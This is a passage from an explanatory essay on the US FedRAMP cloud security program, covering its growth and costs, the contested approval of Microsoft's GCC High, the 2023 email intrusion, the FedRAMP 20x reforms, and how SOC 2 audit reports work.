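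For example, one agency might use a service to publish maps of national parks and accept that the provider will take six months to fix a flaw in how it encrypts stored files. A second agency might want to store the names of police informants on the same service. Under the presumption, the second agency doesn't have to repeat the assessor's tests, but its official still has to decide whether six months with that flaw is acceptable for informants' names. The agency also has to make sure its own part of the shared controls works. FindLaw's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* shows that the act leaves agencies' existing duties under federal security law in place.

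The presumption makes agencies rely more on the first review but does nothing to improve it. Agencies can override the presumption when a package is seriously deficient, but they have to examine the package closely to discover that, and reuse is attractive largely because it lets them avoid that work. According to FedRAMP, the act expires on December 23, 2027, so Congress will have to decide whether to keep the arrangement.

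### How much did use grow?

GAO counted FedRAMP authorizations at 24 major agencies, where one authorization means one agency's approval of one service. The total rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. Growth slowed from about 50% a year in the first period to about 13% a year in the second.

These figures come from FedRAMP's central office. For those in GAO's first report, the office relied on letters that agencies sent in voluntarily. GAO's sample suggests that many letters never arrived, so the true totals were probably higher. Some of the growth could also reflect better reporting.

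The number of approved services grew slowly at first. In April 2023 there were 300, with an average of nearly five authorizations each, so agencies were clearly reusing assessments. FedRAMP reports a little more than 350 services after 13 years, or about 27 a year. The pace has since picked up. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported 502 services in the first half of 2026, and in November FedRAMP listed 557. The total has grown by about 100 a year since October 2024. Only 37 services hold certifications under the newer 20x route, but nearly 100 more products have started on it, according to Will.

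In fiscal year 2025, agencies issued 350 new authorizations by reusing existing packages, compared with 131 new service approvals through the traditional route. Reuse was the program's main purpose, so the reuse count is probably the most useful figure for judging it. But FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its public marketplace in July 2026.

### Would agencies have moved to the cloud anyway?

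Many agencies would have moved to the cloud without FedRAMP. Private companies did, and the budget office had ordered agencies to move a year before the program existed. GAO had no comparable group of agencies outside the program, so the growth in authorizations doesn't show how much of the move was due to FedRAMP rather than to the order or the wider shift to the cloud.

The count can also rise without any new use of the cloud. In GAO's survey for the 2019 report, one agency said it used 90 cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. If it had then put all 90 through the program, the government's total would have risen by 90 with no change in the software the agency's staff used.

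Agencies often wanted cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, and many used them anyway. In that survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported a total of 247 unauthorized services. Agencies also reported 590 FedRAMP authorizations, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Some officials said that no approved provider met their needs. Another said that providers found compliance too expensive unless enough federal customers wanted the service. One agency had issued its own authorization because the provider was taking so long to get through FedRAMP. Waiting for FedRAMP would have delayed adoption at that agency.

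As of early fiscal year 2023, only nine agencies, including GSA, told the budget office that they were using unauthorized services. The low number may not show progress, because agencies were now reporting to the office that sets the rule, whereas GAO had kept their survey answers anonymous. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) were not among the nine, yet both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, perhaps in a different period. The requirement was also weaker than it sounded. In 2019, a lawyer for the budget office told GAO that the office had no mechanism for enforcing its FedRAMP guidance. GAO replied that the office could and should hold agencies to its policies.

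The best evidence that FedRAMP itself saved time comes from the agencies that reused its work. In the 2019 report, 21 of 23 agencies said that relying on the Joint Authorization Board's approvals reduced their costs and effort, and 22 of 23 found the outside assessments useful. These are opinions, since GAO didn't measure the hours saved, but they are plausible because reading a finished assessment is surely quicker than commissioning a new one.

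The program was slow to authorize a service for its first agency. According to FedRAMP's 2025 account, a new provider could expect to spend two to three years on the whole process, if it found a sponsor at all. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that even after a service was authorized, approval of a significant change took 4 to 12 months. That delay was a serious drawback for software that may change every week.

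FedRAMP probably slowed adoption for the first agency to use a service and sped it up for later agencies that reused its approval. The net effect depends on how many agencies reused each approval and on the unknown number of useful services whose providers never applied. The growth in authorizations is therefore good evidence that agencies used FedRAMP, but weak evidence that it moved them to the cloud faster.

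### Who could afford it?

Eight providers gave GAO cost estimates for its 2024 report, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaling about $12.4 million. The estimates covered different things. One provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's estimate of $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The low end of the range therefore probably understates the full cost.

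The average cost is about $1.55 million per provider. At nearly five authorizations per service, a typical provider would have spent a little over $300,000 per agency customer. A large company with 30 agency customers would have spent about $50,000 for each, whereas a start-up with one would have to recover $1.55 million from a single contract. Eight companies are too few for a reliable average, but start-ups would face the same problem at any similar cost, because providers spend most of the money before their first sale.

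Agencies that sponsored services also had costs. VA estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored, while the Small Business Administration estimated $18,000 for each of its two. Treasury's estimates were as high as $706,000. Some agencies included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service, so the figures can't be used to compare the agencies' efficiency. GAO wanted the budget office to make agencies track costs consistently, since otherwise nobody could tell whether reforms were making the process cheaper. After public comment, FedRAMP (2026) decided in a February notice not to collect or publish prices for cloud services or assessors.

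Four providers, two of them small businesses, told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted to use their services but didn't want to pay for the first review. Each agency does better if another one goes first, so a useful service could lack a sponsor even when several agencies wanted it. The Joint Authorization Board might have solved this, but it preferred services that agencies already used, which favored established companies.

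None of this proves that FedRAMP increased large vendors' share of federal business, which GAO didn't measure. The government has also tried to make entry easier. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed a temporary route to certification that doesn't require a sponsor, partly to help providers whose sponsors had unexpectedly dropped out the year before. VA has told its buyers that a vendor doesn't need to be certified already to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). VA's policy helps vendors make a first sale, but it doesn't make the assessment cheaper.

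### What did the money buy?

In GAO's 2019 report, 11 agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, and 10 said security had stayed the same. One said its data had become less secure because moving to the cloud had left it with less control over the data and less ability to see what happened to it. The result is mildly encouraging, but the agencies were giving impressions, and GAO didn't compare their answers with records of breaches.

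There is better evidence that FedRAMP changed what vendors built. Eight of the providers in the 2024 report, including three small businesses, said they had to make costly changes to meet the requirements. Many had designed their services for commercial customers and had to rebuild part of the infrastructure. Two had to change how they encrypted data. The prospect of federal sales therefore led some companies to add controls. A common baseline also saved vendors from meeting a different list of requirements at every agency. Of 47 providers in GAO's earlier survey, 18 called the standard requirements very beneficial.

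Providers spent some of the money on separate systems and paperwork. Four told GAO they had to duplicate functions, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, in a separate environment for federal customers. Another had to write entirely new security documents to fit FedRAMP's templates. In its 2025 account, FedRAMP said its requirements had in practice forced companies to build government versions of their products that were less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused version. FedRAMP's leaders wanted to replace the old process, so they had reason to stress its faults, but GAO had heard similar complaints before they took over. If this criticism is right, many of the added controls protected only vendors' government customers.

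The common baseline and the reuse of assessments seem worth keeping, and much of the delay came from how FedRAMP organized its reviews. In fiscal year 2025, it assigned nearly all its staff to a backlog of almost 90 services, cleared it, and cut the final review from more than a year to under 30 days. By FedRAMP's own description, central reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, and it now told them to make sure that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk themselves. This is faster and fits the principle that each agency answers for its own data, but it depends on agencies having people to judge the risk. Five of the six agencies that GAO questioned for its 2024 report said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service.

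## Why did FedRAMP approve a service it could not verify?

On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) after FedRAMP's reviewers had concluded that they couldn't properly assess its security. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams meetings, for agencies and contractors with highly sensitive data. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported the case in 2026, using internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously. Microsoft and its assessor dispute parts of their account, but Microsoft acknowledges that it argued with FedRAMP for years.

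### The Justice Department goes first

The Justice Department was the first agency to adopt GCC High. Some officials there worried about who could access court and law enforcement records in the cloud, because department rules required a waiver for anyone who wasn't a US citizen to work on its systems. The department's technology specialists thought GCC High could meet this requirement. Microsoft hired an outside assessor, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service and soon deployed it across the department.

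FedRAMP's central office did not receive the package until April 2020. The rules let agencies use a service during that office's review, and FedRAMP's public marketplace listed GCC High as "in process". Other agencies could see the listing and take the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards.

A vendor that applied a year or two before Microsoft may have had an easier time, because GAO had since found that some agencies' reviews were poor and FedRAMP had started to examine new packages more closely. But a reviewer later told the Justice Department that FedRAMP was asking Microsoft only for what it had asked of every other provider.

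### Where is the data encrypted?

The reviewers soon asked for data flow diagrams, which trace data from one server to the next and mark where the system encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that anyone who intercepts the data can't read it. But an email may pass through a spam filter and an archive before it reaches the mailbox, and a server that has to read the message must decrypt it first. Reviewers most want to examine the places where this happens, and a general statement that the service encrypts email doesn't identify them.

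Microsoft said that drawing this for every service in GCC High was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where on the route encryption started and stopped. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail FedRAMP wanted. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely provided it.

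John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, told ProPublica that something was always missing from the drawings because no standard for them existed. He called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information and provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout. Bergin's complaint is partly fair, because a vendor can't tell when it has finished without a written standard, but the template should have helped with that.

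Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers offered another explanation for the missing diagrams. They said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which contain decades-old code. If so, the missing diagrams were useful evidence, because a company that can't trace its data can't easily show that the data is protected at every step. Microsoft says that its platform is complex because it is unusually broad, and that its products meet federal requirements.

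### What the assessors said in private

Two assessment firms worked on GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. Kratos still recommended the service in its official assessment.

FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such warnings in confidence, because it knew they might not want to criticize a paying client in a formal report. This probably revealed some problems, but only FedRAMP received the warnings. An agency deciding whether to use the service would have read the official report.

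Kratos stands by its recommendation and "absolutely refutes" the claim that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and it doesn't regard its frank conversations with FedRAMP as back-channeling. Coalfire declined to respond, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, said assessors should report problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them. It also said that being paid by the vendor creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

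The claim about these two firms seems to rest on one person's memory. But several people who had worked with or for FedRAMP described the confidential channel, which the program would have had little need for if assessors had been putting everything in their reports. FedRAMP also thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and put it on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

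### From refusal to approval

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over if it still wanted approval. Over three and a half years, his staff had held 18 technical sessions with the company and spent 480 hours on the package. Those hours equal only about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, so the review was long mainly because the two sides spent much of it waiting.

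Microsoft asked government officials for support. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to use its influence. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept what the department and the assessor, Kratos, had already found. He later added that FedRAMP decides who may act as an assessor, so it should take any complaint about Kratos's work to Kratos. FedRAMP did raise the matter with Kratos, but only Microsoft could supply the missing information.

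Rogers maintains, in a statement from Microsoft, that FedRAMP "improperly dismissed" her department's extensive evaluations. She also had a stake in the outcome, because she would have been the responsible official if hackers had broken into a service that FedRAMP had refused to approve. These reasons can explain her position in 2023 without the job Microsoft gave her in 2025. Microsoft says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the decisions on GCC High.

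In the summer of 2024, FedRAMP's new permanent director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The new reviewers got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the many services in GCC High. They found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

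The team still chose to approve the service, with conditions for continued oversight. It wrote in its summary that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", a reason unrelated to the evidence. FedRAMP attached a report that listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. It told agencies to review the package carefully and to put their questions to Microsoft. A single agency was unlikely to get answers that FedRAMP's specialists had failed to get in 18 sessions. Microsoft says it has met the conditions of the approval.

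One of the unknowns came out in 2025, when ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department had wanted GCC High partly because of its citizens-only rule, but the security plan Microsoft gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told department officials about them before 2020, while a Justice employee says officials learned of the arrangement from the press. Microsoft has since ended the practice for government systems.

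### Why refusal became more expensive

Suppose an agency would lose $1 million by choosing the next-best product instead of GCC High. Once it has moved its mail and files to GCC High, leaving would cost another $10 million. Suppose also that reviewers put the expected harm from the weaknesses they can't see at $4 million per agency. Before the agency adopts the service, FedRAMP should refuse, because refusal costs $1 million and avoids $4 million of harm. After adoption, refusal costs $11 million and avoids at most $4 million. The better decision has changed from refusal to approval even though nobody has learned anything new about the service's security.

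Wider use multiplies both the cost of leaving and the expected harm, so in this example the number of agencies doesn't change the answer. It does change the politics, because the particular officials who face the definite expense of moving to another product will object, whereas the harm may never happen. Defense contractors were also using GCC High, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

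These rules also give a vendor less reason to answer quickly, since it can keep selling during the review. There is no evidence that Microsoft stalled on purpose, and according to the Justice official, Bergin complained that the delay was stopping the company from getting the product "into the market full sail".

There was a reasonable case for letting agencies use services during a review. FedRAMP's reviews could take more than a year, and each agency was legally responsible for its own data anyway. The Justice Department also thought the cloud was better than the government's old data centers, which are a fairer comparison than a cloud service with no unknown risks. But FedRAMP could have set a deadline for the diagrams and removed GCC High from the marketplace if Microsoft missed it. The Justice Department could have kept its own authorization, and fewer agencies would have followed its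 example while the questions were open.

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They got in through GCC, Microsoft's cheaper government cloud, which FedRAMP had already authorized. White House officials then encouraged Conrad to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else, and he ended the GCC High review within months.

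The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the theft worked. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the mail system accepts as proof of who the user is. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and they used it to sign their own tokens. Because of a separate flaw, the mail system also accepted these tokens for company and government accounts, so the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

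Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, called the theft preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. At the time of the report, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

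The State Department discovered the theft, not Microsoft or FedRAMP. Its staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. By the time the department discovered the theft, the hackers had already had access to some mailboxes for weeks. They took about 60,000 emails from the department.

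The board also found that government security requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", so a provider could pass an honest assessment and still handle its keys badly. In the GCC High case, by contrast, FedRAMP had asked for the right evidence but approved the service without it. The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old approvals and convene government experts for special reviews of high-impact services. It also wanted providers to give customers access logs at no extra charge.

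### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025, three months after the GCC High approval but not in response to it. In a letter to the FedRAMP board, reproduced by FedRAMP (2025), Waterman attributed the changes to the 2022 law and the 2024 White House memo. FedRAMP mainly complained that the old process was slow and had never delivered the automation officials kept promising.

Under 20x, a provider has to show that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, each of which states a security result. The old plans mostly described in prose what the provider intended to do. The provider now supplies much of its evidence as structured data (JSON) that agencies' software can read, and it runs automated checks repeatedly instead of preparing for one examination a year. It also notifies agencies of significant changes instead of waiting for approval, which could take months under the old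 process.

Suppose an indicator requires the provider to encrypt all network traffic, and the service has 400 points that accept connections. Every hour, a program tries to connect to each point without encryption, and each attempt should be refused. One day, a point accepts the connection because an engineer allowed unencrypted traffic for a test and forgot to block it again. The program records the failed check and its time, then alerts the engineer, who fixes the problem three hours later. The agency can see the failure and the repair in the data.

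The program makes about 3.5 million checks a year. An assessor who visited once and tested 25 of the 400 points would almost certainly have missed a mistake that lasted three hours. The automated evidence is far better than a one-time sample for finding this kind of error.

The program's results could still be misleading if its list of 400 points is incomplete. A person has to compare the list with what is running and read the code that does the checking. FedRAMP found in its recap of the second 20x pilot that reviews went faster when assessors had examined this code.

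Suppose a server inside the service decrypts every email to scan it for viruses and leaves a readable copy on a disk that other customers' software can reach. All 400 connection points still refuse unencrypted traffic, so the indicator is satisfied every hour. To find the copy, someone has to follow an email through the system and check what each server does with it, which is why FedRAMP wanted the GCC High diagrams.

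The 2023 theft involved both kinds of problem. An automated check on the age of signing keys would have flagged a key from 2016. But a check that every token had a valid signature would have passed the hackers' forgeries, because the signatures were real. To find the other flaw, somebody had to think of trying a consumer token on a government mailbox. A program can then repeat that test every hour, but the indicators won't necessarily lead anyone to think of it.

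The old process wasn't good at judging designs either, and it approved GCC High. Under 20x, FedRAMP also wants assessors to judge the provider's security decisions instead of checking controls one by one. That could be more thorough than the old process, if assessors know how to do it.

### Two pilots

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered low-impact services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, twice as many as the staff reviewed by the end of the pilot. According to the program's timeline, FedRAMP initially approved 12 services and expected to approve more. The quality of the submissions ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing".

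The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It tested the indicators at the moderate level and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP approved the first group, which it had limited to three services, on March 6. It had approved six more by April 27, and other reviews were still going on.

FedRAMP concluded that the indicators could replace yearly assessments while improving security, and that they freed security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". The pilots show that companies can produce this evidence and reviewers can use it. But they are weak evidence that the indicators improve security, because FedRAMP didn't report comparing breaches or undiscovered flaws in 20x services with those in services approved through the older process.

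The participants weren't typical either. The largest category in the first pilot was compliance management software, whose makers are presumably better than most at producing compliance evidence. The second pilot admitted only services that had passed the first, AI services that FedRAMP had prioritized, and certain critical tools, including compliance software. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. This is a problem because the scheme relies on them to judge what automated checks can't.

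Diagrams had a much smaller role. FedRAMP's rules for the first pilot listed them among the "helpful additional items" that a provider could include. Making diagrams optional is easier to defend for a low-impact service than for one like GCC High. Several providers in the second pilot presented clear diagrams of their systems anyway.

### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, 2026, and they took effect on July 4. The 20x route opened on August 3 for Class A, a new entry level, and on August 31 for Classes B and C, which roughly correspond to the old low and moderate levels. FedRAMP says it will accept no new applications under the older Rev5 route after June 11, 2027, and that existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

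FedRAMP is replacing the system security plan with a record of the provider's security decisions, because it considers what a provider has done more relevant than what it plans to do. It has also abolished the lists of weaknesses with repair dates, which it found providers had mostly used to put off repairs. Providers now list the weaknesses they have accepted. This is more honest, but agencies lose a repair date they could hold the provider to.

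FedRAMP has also relaxed its rules on encryption. It used to assume that all federal customers' data was sensitive, so providers had to protect all of it with encryption that met a federal standard. It now expects this only for sensitive data. Providers document where they use such encryption, and each agency decides whether that is enough for its purposes. This saves a public map service some money, but an agency with more sensitive data has to read the documentation carefully.

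Independent assessors remain part of the process. From January 1, 2027, providers must have every Key Security Indicator independently assessed each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

Few services have been certified through the new route. Excluding pilots, Will counted seven certifications in Class A and one in Class C in early November. There were none in Class D, which replaces the old high level, and FedRAMP didn't publish proposed requirements for a Class D pilot until October 15. The new route therefore hasn't yet been tested on a service as sensitive as GCC High, and it may never be tested on one with as much old code.

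### Faster approvals, fewer people

FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025. It has roughly two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, after the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut both. If 24 employees each spent 1,800 hours a year only on reviews, they would have 300 hours for each of the 144 authorizations. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High without getting past its email service. Most services are much simpler, and structured evidence should take less time to read, but FedRAMP has little time for another review like that. It has tried to add expertise, and was recruiting cloud security engineers at several levels of seniority when it announced its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

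The small staff does enforce rules that are easy to check. In July 2026, FedRAMP sent an emergency test message to every provider's security contact. Providers of 652 services responded. Ten certified services failed the test despite repeated reminders, and FedRAMP began revoking their certifications. A missed email is much easier to prove than an unsound design, and removing a service that has few users causes the government little disruption.

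Officials also describe FedRAMP's job more modestly than they did two years ago. Under the 2024 memo, FedRAMP was supposed to have enough expertise to check providers' security claims itself. GSA told ProPublica in 2026 that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. Some people who used to work for FedRAMP think it has become little more than a rubber stamp. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memo, said the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

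GSA's description has some merit because it discourages agencies from assuming that FedRAMP has checked more than it has. Under this description, FedRAMP can also do its job properly and still certify a service that is unsafe for a particular agency, as long as that agency could see the danger from the documents.

In December 2025, FedRAMP said it would itself act as the assessor for three AI services under FedRAMP 20x, which it had never done before. This removes the problem of the vendor being the assessor's client. But FedRAMP also said this would help in "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services" across government, so it had its own reason to want the services to pass. Waterman promised that his team would meet with agencies and walk them through the evidence.

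Most services won't come with that help, so agencies will need their own people to read the evidence and watch what happens afterwards. The State Department caught the 2023 theft because it had such people and had paid for the right log.

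## How does a SOC 2 report work, and when is it a formality?

A private company that buys software has no program like FedRAMP to vet vendors for it. It usually gets a SOC 2 report, signed by an accountant whom the vendor chose and paid. The report may reflect months of testing or be little more than a template with the vendor's name filled in, and buyers can't tell which from the badge on the vendor's website.

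### From payroll audits to sales calls

SOC 2 grew out of SAS 70, a standard for financial auditors that the AICPA issued in 1992. When a company paid another firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor needed to know whether the payroll firm's figures were reliable. Under SAS 70, one auditor could examine the payroll firm and write a report for the auditors of all its customers. The standard covered controls that affect financial statements. But as companies moved more data to outside firms, vendors started showing customers SAS 70 reports as proof of good security. Some called themselves "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed.

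In 2011, the AICPA introduced a family of SOC reports. SOC 1 kept the financial purpose, and SOC 2 gave vendors a proper way to report on security. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says that only licensed accountants may sign these reports, and that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The evidence may still be weaker, because an accountant can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but nobody outside the company records whether its engineers review each other's code.

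The law generally doesn't require a SOC 2 report, but many customers do. Purchasing departments demand one, and sales teams rush to get it. Once the vendor hands it over, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In June 2026, Scytale, which sells compliance software, sent a truck with an LED screen through New York's Tech Week. Its message to start-ups was that a customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing*). Scytale was advertising, but it presumably expected founders to recognize the situation.

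### The AICPA writes the criteria, the vendor writes the controls

A SOC 2 report can cover up to five categories. Security means keeping out people who shouldn't have access, and availability means the service runs when customers need it. Processing integrity means the system handles data completely and correctly. Confidentiality covers business information the vendor has promised to protect, such as a customer's contracts, while privacy covers personal information.

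Each category has criteria that describe results and leave the method open. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) points out that the AICPA's document does not define the controls. The vendor designs them. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria "requires judgment" and therefore adds "points of focus", which are hints about what a good control might include.

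In 2022, the AICPA revised the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* overstates the revisions by describing them as new control requirements. One revision covers accurate data flow diagrams, which FedRAMP spent years trying to get from Microsoft. A company doesn't have to follow every point of focus, so a buyer can't infer from a SOC 2 report that such diagrams exist.

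The finished report usually has five parts. Three are the accountant's opinion, management's signed assertion, and management's description of the system, including the software and suppliers it uses. The fourth, often the longest, is a table of controls with the accountant's tests and results. In the last part, management can add remarks, such as an explanation of why a control failed. In Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026), about a company that runs online forums, the accountant expresses no opinion on such explanations.

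### One control, from criterion to opinion

Under SOC 2, unlike FedRAMP, the vendor sets its own deadline for removing a departed employee's access. Under the AICPA's criterion, a company should remove people's credentials once they are no longer authorized, but the criterion sets no deadline. A software company might write a control such as "IT staff disable all of a leaver's accounts within one business day".

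For a Type 1 report, the accountant picks a date, reads the procedure, and perhaps checks that the personnel system notifies the IT staff. If following the procedure would satisfy the criterion, the accountant can approve its design without testing whether the staff follow it all year.

For a Type 2 report, the accountant asks for a list of everyone who left during the period and compares it with payroll records, in case someone is missing. Say 60 people left. The accountant picks 15 of them and compares each person's last day with the time the accounts closed. Fourteen closed on time, and one contractor's account stayed open for nine days. The accountant records this as an exception, meaning a case in which the control didn't work as written. (A sample of 15 can easily miss a rare failure.)

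A less careful accountant could ask the IT manager whether staff close accounts promptly, then write down the answer. Accountants call this inquiry, and it is a legitimate part of an examination. But *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, warns that a rushed report may rely on it too heavily.

The accountant then decides whether the company still met the criterion. If the logs show that the contractor never logged in after leaving, and a monthly review of accounts caught the mistake, the accountant will probably give an unqualified, or "clean", opinion and list the exception in the table. If seven of the 15 accounts had stayed open and nothing else would have caught them, the accountant should give a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls met the criteria except in this respect. For worse or more widespread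 failures, the accountant can give an adverse opinion. An accountant who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

A clean opinion can therefore come with failed tests, and a buyer has to read the table to find them. Some controls also go untested. If a company had no security incidents during the period, the accountant can't test how well it responds to them and should say so in the results.

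### Two clean reports can mean different things

Two companies might both take four days to close a departing employee's accounts. If one company's controls require closure within one business day and the other's allow seven days, the first fails the test for every person in the sample and the second passes every time. The second company gets the better report, though its security is no better. An accountant should reject a deadline of 60 days, because judging the design of the controls is part of the job, but the criterion gives little basis for judging deadlines between one day and seven.

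Management sets the scope and the period, and decides whether the report will be Type 1 or Type 2 (KPMG, 2025). Management can also leave out a supplier's controls, such as those of the cloud company that hosts its servers. A buyer who cares about those controls then needs the supplier's report too.

Real reports vary in scope and in the period they cover. Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers all five categories at a leasing company over a year. Discourse's *SOC 2 Report* (2024) also covers a year, but only security. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a travel company, covers three months. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), from a research group that tests AI systems, examines the design of the controls on one platform as of a single day.

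| Company | Type | Categories | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prog Leasing | 2 | All five | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Discourse | 2 | Security | June 2023 to May 2024 |
| ATPI | 2 | Security, availability | December 2024 to February 2025 |
| METR | 1 | Security | August 1, 2025 |

All four companies could truthfully say "we have a SOC 2 report". Pawlicki objects to badges because a badge would imply that all four had done the same things. A buyer who sees only the badge can't know whether anyone tested the controls in operation, or whether the examination covered the category that matters most to the buyer.

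There is a good case for letting vendors choose what their reports cover. A company that hosts public forums has less need of a report on processing integrity than one that calculates lease payments, and a fixed list of controls would probably suit neither. SOC 2 fits each company better than uniform requirements like those in the American Common Criteria profiles would, but readers have to compare vendors themselves. Discourse's 2024 report is intended only for people with "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of its services, which a purchasing employee with forty vendors to approve may not have.

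### What compliance software does

Companies used to prepare for a SOC 2 examination by sending the accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance-automation platforms now collect much of this evidence by connecting to the company's systems. A platform can compare the login system's list of active accounts with the personnel records every day and flag anyone who has left but still has an open account. The company can then fix the problem in hours instead of discovering it at the next audit, and the accountant can see the records in one place. Even accountants who criticize the platforms acknowledge that they make examinations more efficient.

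Dozens of companies now sell these tools, according to the February article, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. A Type 1 report can be quick because it covers a single date. But no software can get a company from nothing to a Type 2 report within days, because the controls have to operate for the whole period first.

Most platform companies can't sign the report because they aren't accounting firms, so some have built networks of accountants to refer clients to. These are often small firms, sometimes with staff overseas. Marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. A firm with ten examiners, each working 1,800 hours a year, would have nine hours for each of 2,000 reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says of some firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them all the same apart from the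 client's logo.

This arrangement also gives the accountant a reason to please the platform. Suppose a small accounting firm gets 200 of its 220 clients from one platform, which may have promised them all a quick audit with a good result. The firm could survive losing one client over a qualified opinion, but losing the platform would end most of its business. KPMG therefore tells companies to check whether an accountant who has a business relationship with their platform is still independent. Contracts can make the problem worse by limiting the accountant's power to set the scope, get evidence or report deficiencies.

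Established accounting firms have a commercial reason to criticize cheap competitors, and mid-sized firms are under heavy pressure on fees. Platform companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Both sides are probably right about part of the market. Software can collect evidence without threatening the accountant's independence, but if it also wrote the accountant's conclusions, the accountant would only have to sign them.

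### The Delve affair

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American compliance platform, of doing that. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, who had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Delve in 2023. It joined the start-up program Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The accuser, who writes as DeepDelver, worked for a former Delve customer and compared notes with people at other customers (*Delve*, 2026). No court or regulator seems to have ruled on the accusations.

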